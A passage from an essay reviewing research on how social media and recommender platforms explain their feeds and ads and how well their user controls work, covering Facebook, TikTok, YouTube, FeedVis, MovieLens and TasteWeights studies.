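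Meta began explaining its own part in the process in 2023. Pavón (2023), in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency*, announced that the button would also show topics from people's activity, on Facebook and elsewhere, that "may inform" the models behind their ads. Meta added the feature to Instagram later that year and to Reels, Instagram's short videos, in April 2025. Three Meta engineers explained why this had been difficult in *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* (Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, 2023). The models connect activity to ads in ways people would not find intuitive, several models feed into one another, and the explanation has to appear within a second or two. A list of topics is a reasonable compromise, but users can't tell from "may inform" whether any of the topics affected the ad they are seeing.

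The newest study of the redesign, *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026), analysed 38,011 explanations that Facebook users in Germany received between 2017 and 2025. The DSA is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain their ads. After 2023, Facebook separated the advertiser's choices from its own inferences more clearly, but it also dropped details such as employer and education and became vaguer about where its data came from.

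In a recent sample, Benzaamia and colleagues rated 98.6% of Facebook's explanation texts as precise, but their standard was low. A text counted as precise if it gave a category and a value, such as an age range, so "Aged 18 and over, in Germany" would pass.

They also found an error at Google similar to the old location error. They ran a YouTube campaign that specified only a location, France, and left the rest to Google's software. In its public record of ads, Google also listed demographic information and contextual signals as the advertiser's choices.

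### Pressing "See less"

Facebook also lets users mark a topic "See less", promising that "you won't get as many ads about that topic" and that advertisers won't be able to target them by their interest in it. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) tested this control with 201 people, who shared 3,868 ads over three rounds about a week apart. Some had young children and were assigned the topic of parenting, while the others had dieted in the past and were assigned body weight control. In the second round, a randomly chosen half of each group was told to mark their topic "See less".

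The researchers scored every ad as related to the topic (1), somewhat related (0.5) or unrelated (0). These are the average scores, as percentages:

| Topic and group | First round | Last round | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% | −2.4 |
| Parenting, no action | 13.0% | 19.1% | +6.1 |
| Weight control, "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% | +7.6 |
| Weight control, no action | 2.9% | 16.1% | +13.2 |

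Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova call the control ineffective. But on both topics, people who used "See less" did better than those who took no action, by 8.5 and 5.6 points. With only seven ads per person in the last round, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The control clearly did not stop the ads, though, and people who used it on weight control ads saw more of them than before.

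The study itself probably caused some of the increase. Most participants had seen no ads on their topic at first, so the researchers asked them to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, which report visits to Meta. Castleman and Korolova argue that "See less" should work despite these visits, and Facebook's promise supports them. But the control blocks targeting by interest. A company can also target people who visited its site, and users have to turn that off elsewhere.

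There was weak evidence that the control worked less well for people who fitted the usual profile. Among those who chose "See less" for parenting, related ads rose slightly for women aged 25 to 45 and fell sharply for everyone else. If this difference is real, Meta relied less on these women's explicit choice than on what it could guess from their age and sex. There was no such difference for the weight control topic.

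Most explanations of ads on the unwanted topics gave only generic information, such as age, gender, language or the United States as a location. So did 67% of explanations for local ads, such as those for property or events in a particular town. This information didn't tell participants why the ads kept coming. It also didn't help them choose which setting to try next, because no ad control corresponds to being an adult in the United States. Castleman and Korolova suspect that Advantage+ is responsible for the generic explanations, but they could not confirm this because Meta doesn't tell users which ads Advantage+ handles.

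## TikTok's "Why this video" and "Not interested"

Researchers could check Facebook's ad explanations because they had chosen the audience for the ads themselves. They can't do this for ordinary TikTok videos, because the company's software decides who sees them, but they can control the user's behaviour. They do this with a sock-puppet account, which follows a script to test a platform from outside. If the account never comments, any explanation that mentions the user's comments must be wrong.

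Such accounts have tested TikTok's "Why this video" explanation and its "Not interested" control on "For You", the main feed, which plays short videos one after another. The explanation did badly, but the control worked better than its reputation suggests, at least while the accounts kept using it.

### The reasons in the Share menu

A TikTok user can find out why a video appeared by opening the Share menu and tapping a question mark labelled "Why this video". Popular Science's *TikTok to tell users the ‘why’ behind ‘For You’* listed some of the possible reasons when the feature was new. The video might resemble something the user had interacted with or searched for, or come from an account she followed. Social Media Today noted that TikTok introduced the reasons with "may include", a hedge much like Facebook's.

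A journalist at the news site dot.LA tried "Why this video" and got two reasons for one video: "you shared similar videos" and "this video is popular in your country". The journalist sent recipes to friends, so the first reason could have been about recipes, but it could also have been about a Christmas song that was popular on the app, or about sharing other videos with thousands of likes. Even if the reason was true, the journalist couldn't tell from it what to do differently.

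### Comments that nobody had made

*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used sock-puppet accounts to collect many TikTok videos and the reasons TikTok gave for showing them. Some accounts did not engage with videos, while others liked, shared or followed, according to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), which reused one of the study's measures.

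Mousavi and colleagues judged the explanations on accuracy and comprehensiveness. For both, they compared the reasons with what the account had done and with the video's metadata, meaning details such as its hashtags. Suppose an account has liked ten videos about baking and done nothing else, and TikTok recommends another baking video:

- "You liked similar videos" is accurate, because the likes exist and the videos are alike.
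- "You commented on similar videos" is inaccurate, because there are no comments.
- "This video is popular in your country" may be accurate, but on its own it is not comprehensive, because it leaves out the likes.

Mosnar and colleagues borrowed a measure that counts two videos as similar if they share at least one hashtag. This is a rough test, since people put tags such as "fyp" (for "For You page") on videos about anything. Mosnar and colleagues removed the most generic tags before using it.

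TikTok's explanations always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. Many of the personal reasons did not fit the accounts' behaviour. One account that had never commented on anything got the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos.

That result doesn't depend on hashtags or on any knowledge of how TikTok ranks videos. It is also a minimum for that account, because other reasons could have been wrong in ways that were harder to detect. The words "may include" don't excuse the error, because they only qualify whether a reason affected the ranking, not whether the user had commented.

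A reason can pass this kind of check without being faithful, like the "posted recently" label in the three-post feed. Mousavi and colleagues could rule out some reasons as impossible, but they couldn't see which of the possible ones had put the video in the feed.

A user who never comments can easily spot the false reason, but one who comments occasionally can't and may change the wrong habit.

The 34% may be out of date. Mosnar and colleagues repeated older TikTok audits in early 2025 and got noticeably different results. They found that watching affected the feed most, whereas earlier researchers had found that following an account did. They also requested TikTok's own records of their accounts and found that most of the likes and follows made through the website were missing. This could mislead anyone testing whether explanations are comprehensive, because an explanation may leave out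 a like only because TikTok never recorded it.

### Copying an account

The "Not interested" button is in the same Share menu, and it also appears when users hold a finger on the video. Some users complain that it doesn't work. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the button on the mobile app, which most people use and which had features the website lacked.

To measure what a button does, researchers need to know what the feed would have looked like if nobody had pressed it. Two accounts with different histories can't show that, since any difference between their feeds might come from the past. Kaplan and colleagues solved this by cloning accounts:

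1. They recorded the messages that the app sent to TikTok about which videos an account had watched and skipped.
2. They rewrote the messages so that they appeared to come from a new account.
3. They sent them to TikTok, whose software then treated the new account as if it had watched and skipped the same videos.

One account can have several clones with the same past, and each can then do something different.

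To check the method, the researchers made four clones of an account that had been watching cooking videos. They requested the next 200 videos for every account through a part of the app that doesn't report whether anyone watched them, so that measuring the feeds wouldn't change them. The clones got about as many cooking videos as the original, and considerably more than three accounts with no history. The degree of personalisation had carried over, although the feeds weren't identical because TikTok's selection is partly random.

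### Watching, skipping and pressing the button

The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. Cooking and fitness videos are both common, but cooking videos are mostly harmless, while fitness videos can promote unrealistic bodies. Betting videos are rarer and can encourage gambling. A language model judged whether each video was on topic using its description, hashtags and similar information. It agreed with the majority of four human raters about 94% to 96% of the time, but it missed roughly a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true figures for cooking are probably somewhat higher than reported.

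In the first phase, an account for each topic searched for that topic and watched 25 of the results. Each account then went through 200 videos in the "For You" feed, watching those on its topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. The cooking and betting accounts each got 89 videos on their topic, and the fitness account got 76. An account that skipped everything got 17 videos on cooking, three on fitness and three on betting. TikTok tells users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app", which seems to be true for adding an interest to the feed.

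Removing a topic from the feed takes more effort. Kaplan and colleagues first ran a small test with six clones of the cooking account, each shown another 200 videos. Two clones kept watching cooking videos, which made up 30.5% of their feeds. The share was 16% for the two that skipped them and 4.75% (19 of 400 videos) for the two that pressed "Not interested". That last share was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no history.

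Both signals worked, but the explicit one worked much better. This result is stronger than the one for Facebook's "See less", for which Castleman and Korolova found no significant effect on ads.

The main experiment had fifteen runs, five for each topic, with new accounts every time. Each run began with four clones of an account that had watched videos on the topic. In the second phase, two of the clones skipped every video on the topic. The other two watched each one and then marked it "Not interested", which sent TikTok a positive implicit signal along with the negative explicit one. The accounts that used "Not interested" still ended up with significantly fewer videos on the topic than the skipping accounts in ten of the fifteen runs, and skipping worked about as well in the other five.

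In the third phase, each account went through another 200 videos. One skipping account kept skipping, while its twin went back to watching every video on the topic. Of the two accounts that had been using the button, one kept using it and the other also went back to watching. Kaplan and colleagues called it a relapse if the account that had gone back to watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

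| Topic (five runs each) | Button beat skipping in phase two | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Fitness | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Betting | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A relapse by this definition can be small. Suppose the account that keeps pressing the button gets 10 cooking videos out of 200. Under the usual two-sided form of the test, at the researchers' 99% level, its twin would need at least 25 to count as having relapsed, which is an eighth of the feed and far below the 89 of the first phase. Kaplan and colleagues write that the topic again "dominated" many accounts' feeds, but the number of relapses alone doesn't show this. The test can also miss real changes, since a twin with 24 videos would not have counted.

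### A change of mind or a lapse

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* reported that unwanted topics may come back within minutes after users stop pressing the button. But none of the accounts in the experiment simply stopped pressing it. The accounts where the topic came back had gone back to watching it whenever it appeared, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to someone who presses the button for a week and then scrolls past whatever is left.

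A feed that resumes showing videos a user rejected may be working properly, because people change their minds. Someone who marked cooking videos "Not interested" in January but watches every one she gets in March probably wants them again. If the feed ignored this, it would be following an instruction she may have forgotten giving.

People sometimes watch videos they would rather not see. A man trying to stop gambling may press "Not interested" on betting videos because he knows he will watch them if they appear. If he lapses and watches one, and TikTok's software treats that as better evidence of what he wants than the button press, it overrides his considered decision.

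The experiment can't show which description is right, because a script has no preferences. It also doesn't compare the old accounts with a new account that starts watching the topic for the first time. If betting videos returned to the old accounts faster than they reached the new one, TikTok would seem to have kept the old interest on record. If they returned more slowly, the instruction would still be having some effect.

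Some evidence suggests that the software did not discard the button-pressers' instruction as soon as the accounts resumed watching. In the third phase the former skippers and the former button-pressers behaved in the same way, yet the skippers relapsed in 11 of 15 runs and the button-pressers in only 5. However, fifteen runs is a small sample, and the button-pressers usually began the phase with fewer videos on the topic to watch.

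Betting, where an override would do the most harm, had the fewest relapses. TikTok's rules limiting when gambling content can appear may have helped. Betting videos may also be rare, leaving an account little opportunity to start watching them again.

The fairest criticism of "Not interested" is that users can't tell what it does. It could be a lasting block or just one of many signals the software weighs, and in this experiment it behaved like the second. A good explanation would help. If a betting video came back with the reason "you have watched four of these since you marked them 'Not interested'", the man would know why it was there and what to do about it.

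Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote the study, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as promised is a "dark pattern", a deceptive design that violates the EU's Digital Services Act. Since the button did reduce unwanted videos, often by a lot, his argument depends on whether TikTok promises that it will keep them away for good. TikTok had not replied to the site's request for comment by publication.

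Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would get the same results. Their accounts never liked, shared or commented, and they cared about only one topic. They were also more persistent than most people would be, marking every video on the topic for 200 videos in a row. But they didn't take up a new interest, which might have pushed the unwanted videos out faster. The main runs all took place in March and April 2025, and TikTok may have changed the button since. The researchers also note that their results don't contradict users' complaints, because the button can have a statistically significant effect and still do less than people expect.

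### YouTube's buttons in 2022

An older experiment on YouTube shows how much difference real users can make. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, reported on a test by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, with data from 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. As Mozilla explained in its description of the method, the extension assigned each person at random to one of six groups:

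- In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a real instruction: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the viewing history.
- In the fifth group, the button sent nothing. This was a placebo control, used here to show what YouTube would have recommended anyway.
- The sixth group had no extra button, so that the researchers could see whether an easier button led people to give more feedback.

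A model then measured how similar YouTube's later recommendations were to the videos people had rejected. The placebo group served the same purpose as the clones in the TikTok study. Its members had also rejected videos, which made them comparable with the other participants, but YouTube didn't receive their rejections.

Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* gives the results for each instruction:

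| Instruction sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

For every 100 unwanted recommendations that people with the placebo button got, people whose button sent "Not interested" got about 89. Mozilla called the effect of the controls "meager". It also surveyed 2,757 participants and found that people felt the controls did not change their recommendations at all. People may therefore have had slightly more control than they perceived, which is the opposite of a false sense of oversight.

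"Not interested" cut the topic by 84% in the small TikTok cooking test, compared with 11% in Mozilla's YouTube study, but part of that gap could come from differences between the tests rather than the buttons. The cooking test's comparison accounts watched every cooking video, while Mozilla's comparison was with people who went on using YouTube as usual. The TikTok accounts were also run by a script that consistently rejected the whole topic, whereas a volunteer on YouTube might reject one video about vaccines and later watch another that a friend had sent.

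Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 adults in the United States for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* and found that 44% did not know YouTube had a "Not interested" button. Among those who did know, 83% had often used it to get rid of unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. That rating is higher than Mozilla's measurements would suggest, though Mozilla's own volunteers were much less impressed. People who install an extension to investigate YouTube may be more likely to be dissatisfied with it.

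Mozilla also complained, based on a usability review it commissioned, that YouTube's controls were "reactive rather than proactive". People could object to a recommendation but had few ways to say beforehand what they wanted. TikTok's "Not interested" button has the same weakness. A user has to come across a betting video before she can reject it, and the button doesn't show her how her feed will change.

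### A play button and the feeling of control

People can also feel more in control of a feed without gaining more influence over its ranking. In a pilot study reported in *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026), 20 people aged 21 to 28 used their own TikTok accounts on a tablet. A browser extension changed how the feed played but did not change TikTok's ranking system. Everyone tried four versions of the feed in varying order, and the researchers interrupted each session after 4 to 12 minutes. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about their sense of agency, or feeling of control, and guessed how long they had been scrolling.

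| Version of the feed | Sense of agency | Average overestimate of time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal TikTok | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| Pause after a set number of videos | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Tap to play each video | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Having to tap to play significantly raised people's sense of agency, with or without the pauses. The pauses alone made no significant difference. The time estimates varied so much between participants that the averages are only a rough guide.

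Participants gained the ability to decide whether each video played, but they had no new way to tell TikTok what to recommend. A redesigned feed could therefore score well on a questionnaire about feeling in control even if users were no better able to get rid of betting videos. The study had 20 young participants, recruited largely through university chat groups, so it can't show how common this effect is. Monge Roffarello and De Luca also caution that the extra effort of tapping may explain some of it.

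Tapping for every video increased people's sense of agency the most, but they preferred the pauses because tapping spoiled the experience of getting absorbed. One participant said they opened TikTok "to let myself be carried along".

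## Telling Facebook users how their News Feed is filtered

The labels on TikTok videos and Facebook ads can't show users what the software left out. To explain a whole feed, researchers have tried either showing users the missing posts next to the ones they got or describing how the filter works.

Suppose the service with the three-post feed has room for only two posts. It shows A and C and drops B, the only one from an account the user follows. If she later sees all three, she learns that she missed B, but not why. Learning only that predicted watching makes up most of the score would help her understand why posts like B tend to score low, but she still wouldn't know that B exists.

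Researchers have tried both approaches on Facebook's News Feed, the main feed of posts from friends and pages. Neither study gave people new ways to change the feed, but both are useful for the steering hypothesis because they show what people do when they understand a system better and its controls stay the same.

### Who knew there was a filter?

In the early 2010s many people believed that Facebook showed them everything their friends posted. *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness* (Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues, 2014) describes an informal survey of Facebook users in which almost none knew that their feed was filtered.

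In 2015, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, reported on interviews with 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and income. They asked each person to imagine that a friend had shared a public story, and whether it would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. These 25 people thought they missed friends' posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

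Most of the 15 who knew about the filter had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others, and seven had reasoned that nobody could read everything that hundreds of friends posted. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter. Facebook shows page managers how many people each post reaches, so they could see that some posts reached more people than others.

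People who had been on Facebook for longer, or who had more friends there, were no more likely to know that their feed was filtered. Those who knew visited Facebook an average of about 27 times a day, compared with seven for the rest, and all of them had used at least one of the feed's settings. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people have to engage actively with a feed to discover the filter without outside help. That may be right, but knowing about the filter could also have led people to look for its settings.

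In a survey described in Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works*, around half of US adults on Facebook said they did not understand why certain posts appeared in their feed and others didn't. Older users were especially likely to say so.

### Theories about the feed

Without a full explanation of how a feed works, people form their own, which researchers call folk theories. They base these on experience and on what *Behind the Feed* (2026) calls "limited interface signals".

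Several such theories came up in 13 focus groups that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, held in four American cities. According to CJR's *Study* (2017), a summary in the Columbia Journalism Review, the moderators avoided the word "algorithm", and participants used it in only four sessions. One participant insisted that "It's up to me what I see", because people choose whom to follow. Another thought that friends controlled the News Feed, since they supplied the posts. A third said that users' votes on Reddit, a discussion site, put the correct material at the top.

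Each of these theories is partly right, since friends do supply the posts and votes do count on Reddit. But they all leave out the software, so people who believe them will think they have more control than they do, even though no explanation has misled them.

A mistaken theory can also lead people to use the wrong control. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures actually appeared so often because they were popular with other users. Blocking a mother would have removed her other posts too.

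### Every post, side by side

Hamilton and colleagues had pointed out that neither users nor researchers could see Facebook's actual algorithm. Eslami and colleagues got round this with FeedVis, an application that compared the algorithm's results with what people would have seen without it. With the participant logged in, FeedVis collected the posts in her News Feed and everything her friends had posted on their own pages, for a period of up to a week. It then presented them in four views:

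1. The first had two columns. One listed all the friends' posts, and the other only the posts that Facebook had put in the feed, so the hidden posts appeared as gaps.
2. The second sorted friends into "rarely shown" (up to 10% of their posts had appeared), "sometimes shown" (about half) and "mostly shown" (at least 90%).
3. The third let the participant move friends from one of these groups to another.
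4. The fourth showed ten hidden posts and ten shown ones, picked at random, and let her say which she would have switched.

The last two views were a way of asking people what they wanted. They did not change the feed on Facebook.

Fifteen of the people who had not known about the filter were very surprised by the length of the first column. Some found the second view worse. Seven had assumed that certain friends didn't post, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. Others had taken the silence personally, including the woman whose remark gave the paper its title. She had never seen one friend's posts and had concluded that the two of them weren't close.

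These people had been explaining their feeds by their friends' behaviour instead of Facebook's. FeedVis corrected that mistake by revealing the filtering, but it didn't show which factors caused it, so it is neither a faithful nor an unfaithful explanation in the sense used here.

Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or angry about the missing posts, and nine thought Facebook should not choose for them. But 21 came to appreciate the filter by the end of the session. Many of the hidden posts were birthday wishes and comments between their friends, which they were glad to have missed. One participant who had expected to find that Facebook was "screwing it all" ended up with nothing to change.

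This seems to fit the reassurance hypothesis, but reassurance is only a problem when the facts don't support it. The participants had read some of the hidden posts and could judge for themselves whether they wanted them, rather than relying on a plausible sentence from the company.

### Moving friends and moving posts

When participants rearranged their friends, they moved 43% of them to another group on average. When they rearranged posts, they moved only 17%.

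Part of this difference comes from the design, which had three groups of friends but only two of posts, so a friend could be in the wrong place in more ways. If the groups were equal in size and Facebook's choices were unrelated to what people wanted, participants would have moved about 67% of friends and 50% of posts. Facebook still did worse with friends than with posts relative to those figures.

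Eslami and colleagues take the 43% as a sign that the algorithm failed to capture people's strong feelings about who should appear in their feeds. But someone may want their brother "mostly shown", as one participant did, and still not care about a comment he left under a stranger's holiday photo.

 

What people say they want in their feed depends on how they are asked. A control over which friends appear would have produced a very different feed from a control over which posts appear, even though both would have reflected what the same person said she wanted.

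The 17% figure is not necessarily small, either. Suppose a user's friends post 1,000 stories in a week and Facebook hides 700 of them. If she would have liked to see just one in ten of the hidden stories, she is missing 70 a week.

### What people did afterwards

Two to six months later, the researchers emailed the participants to ask whether the study had changed how they used Facebook and how satisfied they were with the News Feed. Thirty replied. Some reported more than one change:

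| Reported change | People (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Tried to influence what appeared in feeds | 21 |
| Used News Feed settings for the first time | 13 |
| Changed how they interacted with friends | 10 |
| Experimented more with Facebook | 4 |
| Used Facebook less | 3 |
| No change in use | 9 |

The settings users discovered were mostly "Most Recent" and "Top Stories", two ways of sorting the feed that Facebook already offered. Some of those who changed how they dealt with friends became choosier about pressing "like", because they now thought of it as an instruction to the software. Others liked more posts so that a friend would keep appearing. A few bypassed the ranking by going straight to friends' pages.

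The paper also reports that 83% of people changed their behaviour, which would be 25 of the 30. But nine reported no change in use, which leaves 21, or 70%. That matches the number who tried to influence the feed, so 70% is the safer figure.

Even 70% may be too high. The email gave liking more posts and switching to "Most Recent" as examples of possible changes, and these were among the changes participants then reported. Some participants may also have learned about the feed's settings from the questionnaire they answered before seeing FeedVis. The study had no control group to separate these influences from the effect of seeing the hidden posts. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and the ten who didn't reply may have had less to report.

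Twenty-four people were at least as satisfied as before, and six were less satisfied. Eslami and colleagues write at one point that knowledge of the algorithm increased satisfaction over time, but the figure of 24 can't show that because it combines people who were more satisfied with people whose satisfaction hadn't changed. Some of the six now worried about what they were missing. The participant who had thought she and her friend weren't close stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

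Eslami and colleagues also say that awareness "bolstered overall feelings of control". The email didn't ask about control, so this claim is based on what people chose to mention. One dissatisfied participant felt "less empowered" because Facebook could change the rules at any time.

The results still support the steering hypothesis over the reassurance hypothesis, since most of those who replied said they intervened more. They learned about controls that already existed and gained a reason to use them. Nobody compared their feeds before and after, so it is unknown whether they also got the feeds they wanted. Switching to "Most Recent" changes the order of a feed. Liking a friend's posts may do so too, but the participants who tried it were acting on a theory they couldn't check with FeedVis.

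### Describing the workings instead

In an online experiment, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, compared how different ways of explaining the News Feed algorithm affected people's beliefs and judgments about the feed. According to *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018), the explanations covered how the News Feed works in general, so they did not show people what was missing from their own feeds.

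All the explanations made people more aware of how the system works and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct, or whether the system behaved sensibly and consistently.

The three-post feed helps explain this pattern. A user who knows the weights can see that the service favours videos she is likely to watch over accounts she follows, which is a kind of bias. She can also see that following another account will add only 0.1 to the score of its posts, so following accounts gives her little control. But she can't tell from the weights whether 0.9 was a good prediction for post A, or whether the software would treat two similar posts alike. To judge that, she has to look at actual posts, including those left out of the feed. FeedVis showed users these posts, but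 not the weights.

Helping people judge whether they have control is also different from giving them control or the feeling of it. If users have no say in what a feed shows, a good explanation should lead them to conclude that, so lower perceived control would be a sign that the explanation had worked. Rader and colleagues studied beliefs and judgments, so we can't tell from their experiment whether anyone went on to change a setting. But because it was an experiment, it is better evidence than the FeedVis interviews that explanations caused the change in awareness.

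People can become more aware of how a feed works and still misunderstand it. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019) tested 199 people's understanding of a university admissions algorithm, measuring both what they understood and what they thought they understood. Explanations that revealed the algorithm's inner workings improved comprehension, and so did interactive ones. The interactive versions worked better but took people longer. Neither the type of explanation nor the level of comprehension affected trust, which is slight evidence against the idea that explanations mainly reassure people.

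Researchers outside Facebook can't easily set such a test for the News Feed, because they don't know the correct answers. The News Feed's ranking also changes over time, unlike an admissions formula in an experiment. *The news feed is not a black box*, by McNally and Bastos, lists 52 documented changes to the ranking between 2011 and 2020, about one every ten weeks.

 

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines later changes. A user who learned in 2018 what moved posts up her feed may have been following outdated advice a year later. General descriptions therefore need regular updates, and users need a way to notice them. One man in the focus groups realised only during the discussion that Instagram no longer showed posts in chronological order, although the company had announced the change in a blog post.

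### Explanations on demand

Facebook added a version of these explanations to the News Feed in 2019. Mayhew (2019), in *Facebook to explain how algorithm picked content on users’ news feeds*, reported that users would find "Why am I seeing this post?" in the menu at the corner of each post, where the company already kept its ad explanations. According to KTVU's *Facebook now explains why you saw a post on the News Feed*, the explanation listed the friend, page or group behind the post, the user's past interactions with that type of post and the post's popularity. The same feature also let people manage what they saw.

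A more recent study suggests that people like the idea of such a feature but may not know that one exists. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 people who used Facebook for at least two hours a day. Participants wanted explanations most when Facebook suggested something unfamiliar, and they wanted them to be brief, free of technical language and available on request. Several worried about their privacy, and one could not understand how Facebook knew what they had been thinking or had discussed with a friend.

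This is nearly the reverse of the problem in Champaign, where most people didn't suspect any filtering. These interviewees assumed that Facebook was selecting posts for them, and some thought it knew more than it probably did. Explaining where the data came from might calm such fears or confirm them. *Exploring Folk Theories* describes a similar tension.

 

In the 12 interviews for *Exploring Folk Theories Of Algorithmic News Curation For Explainable Design*, people wanted transparency but also found it creepy, so they preferred explanations to stay hidden until they asked for them.

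The interviews by Haque and colleagues are better evidence of what people want than of what explanations would do for them. Participants had to imagine receiving an explanation and predict their reaction. Some said they couldn't tell until they had tried it. Others expected to trust Facebook more, or to waste less time on things that didn't interest them. Most of the 30 participants were students, 27 were 30 or younger, and the researchers recruited them through social media.

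Haque and colleagues write that most users had not yet seen such explanations, and that Facebook's were not easy to access. But "Why am I seeing this post?" was already brief, non-technical and available on request, much as the interviewees wanted. If the interviewees had not come across it, putting an explanation in a menu is not enough to make people aware of it. People may also say they want explanations that they would not use. The interviewees asked for reasons when a suggestion was strange or annoying, but Tran and colleagues found signs that people who disliked a suggested restaurant were less likely to open the explanation.

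Explanations on request also don't help users who are unaware of the filter. The 25 people in the FeedVis interviews who thought they were seeing everything had no reason to ask why a post was missing. Eslami and colleagues argue that such users need some direct intervention, because they won't look for a help page about a filter they have never heard of. A notice in the feed, such as "41 posts from your friends are not shown here", would reach them, and they could press it to learn more.

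One person Haque and colleagues interviewed said it would be enough for Facebook to explain that it suggested a group because the user belongs to a similar one with eight of the same members. A user could check that against her own list of groups. If she didn't want the suggestion, she would also know which membership had prompted it, though she might have to leave a group she liked to stop it.

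## Recommenders that show the effect of a change as the user makes it

A Facebook user who learns which of her groups led to a suggestion still has to work out what to do about it. Some research systems put the explanation and the control on the same screen, so users can see the recommendations change as they adjust a setting.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on interface design, argues that software should let people explore outcomes in advance, and that this reduces the need to explain them later. In the three-post feed, a user who has dragged the slider and watched B overtake A knows why B is above A, so she doesn't need a label under B to explain it.

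How long a preview stays useful depends on what the software is ranking. A film catalogue changes slowly, so a preview is a good guide to next week's recommendations. A social media feed gets new posts all the time, so a preview can show only how a setting would sort the current ones.

### How much should popularity count?

*Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* summarises a 2015 experiment by Harper and colleagues at GroupLens, the Minnesota research group behind MovieLens. Users could adjust how much a film's popularity counted in the ranking formula and saw which films entered or left their list as a result.

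A simplified version of such a formula is:

Score = predicted rating + w × popularity

The predicted rating is out of 5, popularity runs from 0 to 1, and the user chooses w. In this invented example, the list has room for two films:

| Film | Predicted rating | Popularity | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.6 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known drama | 4.6 | 0.1 | 4.60 | 4.66 | 4.70 |
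| Festival comedy | 4.4 | 0.2 | 4.40 | 4.52 | 4.60 |
| Hit thriller | 4.2 | 0.9 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 5.10 |
| Blockbuster sequel | 3.9 | 1.0 | 3.90 | 4.50 | 4.90 |

At w = 1, for example, the thriller scores 4.2 + 0.9 = 5.10.

With w at 0, the user gets the drama and the comedy. At 0.6, the thriller replaces the comedy, and at 1 the list contains only the two hits. She can learn this by moving the control, without seeing the formula.

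It helps users to see which films a change removes from the list as well as which it adds. Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024), in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, argue that people have to notice a system's choice before they can correct it, and that omissions are hard to notice. One of them searched Google for the chance of having twins at different ages and got two automatic answers with rates for women over 35. Both left out the rate for younger women, which was even higher, and the fact that all the figures came from fertility treatment. A preview that showed only the new list of films would have a similar fault, because a user who turned up popularity might never notice that a comedy had dropped off the list.

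Users in the MovieLens experiment said the adjusted list fitted their preferences better than the original and was more helpful for finding something to watch. Some wanted to keep the ranking they had, while others wanted completely different films at the top. Most shifted their recommendations toward more popular films, and a minority shifted them toward more obscure ones.

People may rate a list more highly because they have just tuned it themselves. Researchers can measure this effect by giving some people a placebo control, as in the feed-slider experiment in the next section. But the effect can't easily explain why most people moved the setting in the same direction.

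That shared direction also weakens the case for giving everyone a control. If MovieLens was recommending films that were too obscure for most of its users, GroupLens could have changed the default so that they didn't have to adjust it themselves. The control matters more to the minority, because a new default would have made their recommendations worse.

### Seeing the connections and setting the weights

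When a control shows its effect immediately, researchers can't easily tell whether the explanation or the control helped the user. Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues separated the two effects in *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (2012), using TasteWeights, which recommends bands based on the music that a user and her Facebook friends have "liked".

TasteWeights gives each friend a weight that depends on how much the friend's likes overlap with the user's. A band's score is the sum of the weights of the friends who like it. Suppose Anna has a weight of 0.6, Ben 0.3 and Carla 0.2. A band that only Anna likes scores 0.6 and ranks above a band that only Ben and Carla like, which scores 0.5. If the user cuts Anna's weight to 0.4, the order reverses.

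The 267 participants were adult Facebook users in the United States. The experiment had two stages:

1. In the control stage, one group adjusted the weights of bands they had liked, another adjusted the weights of their friends, and a third skipped the stage.
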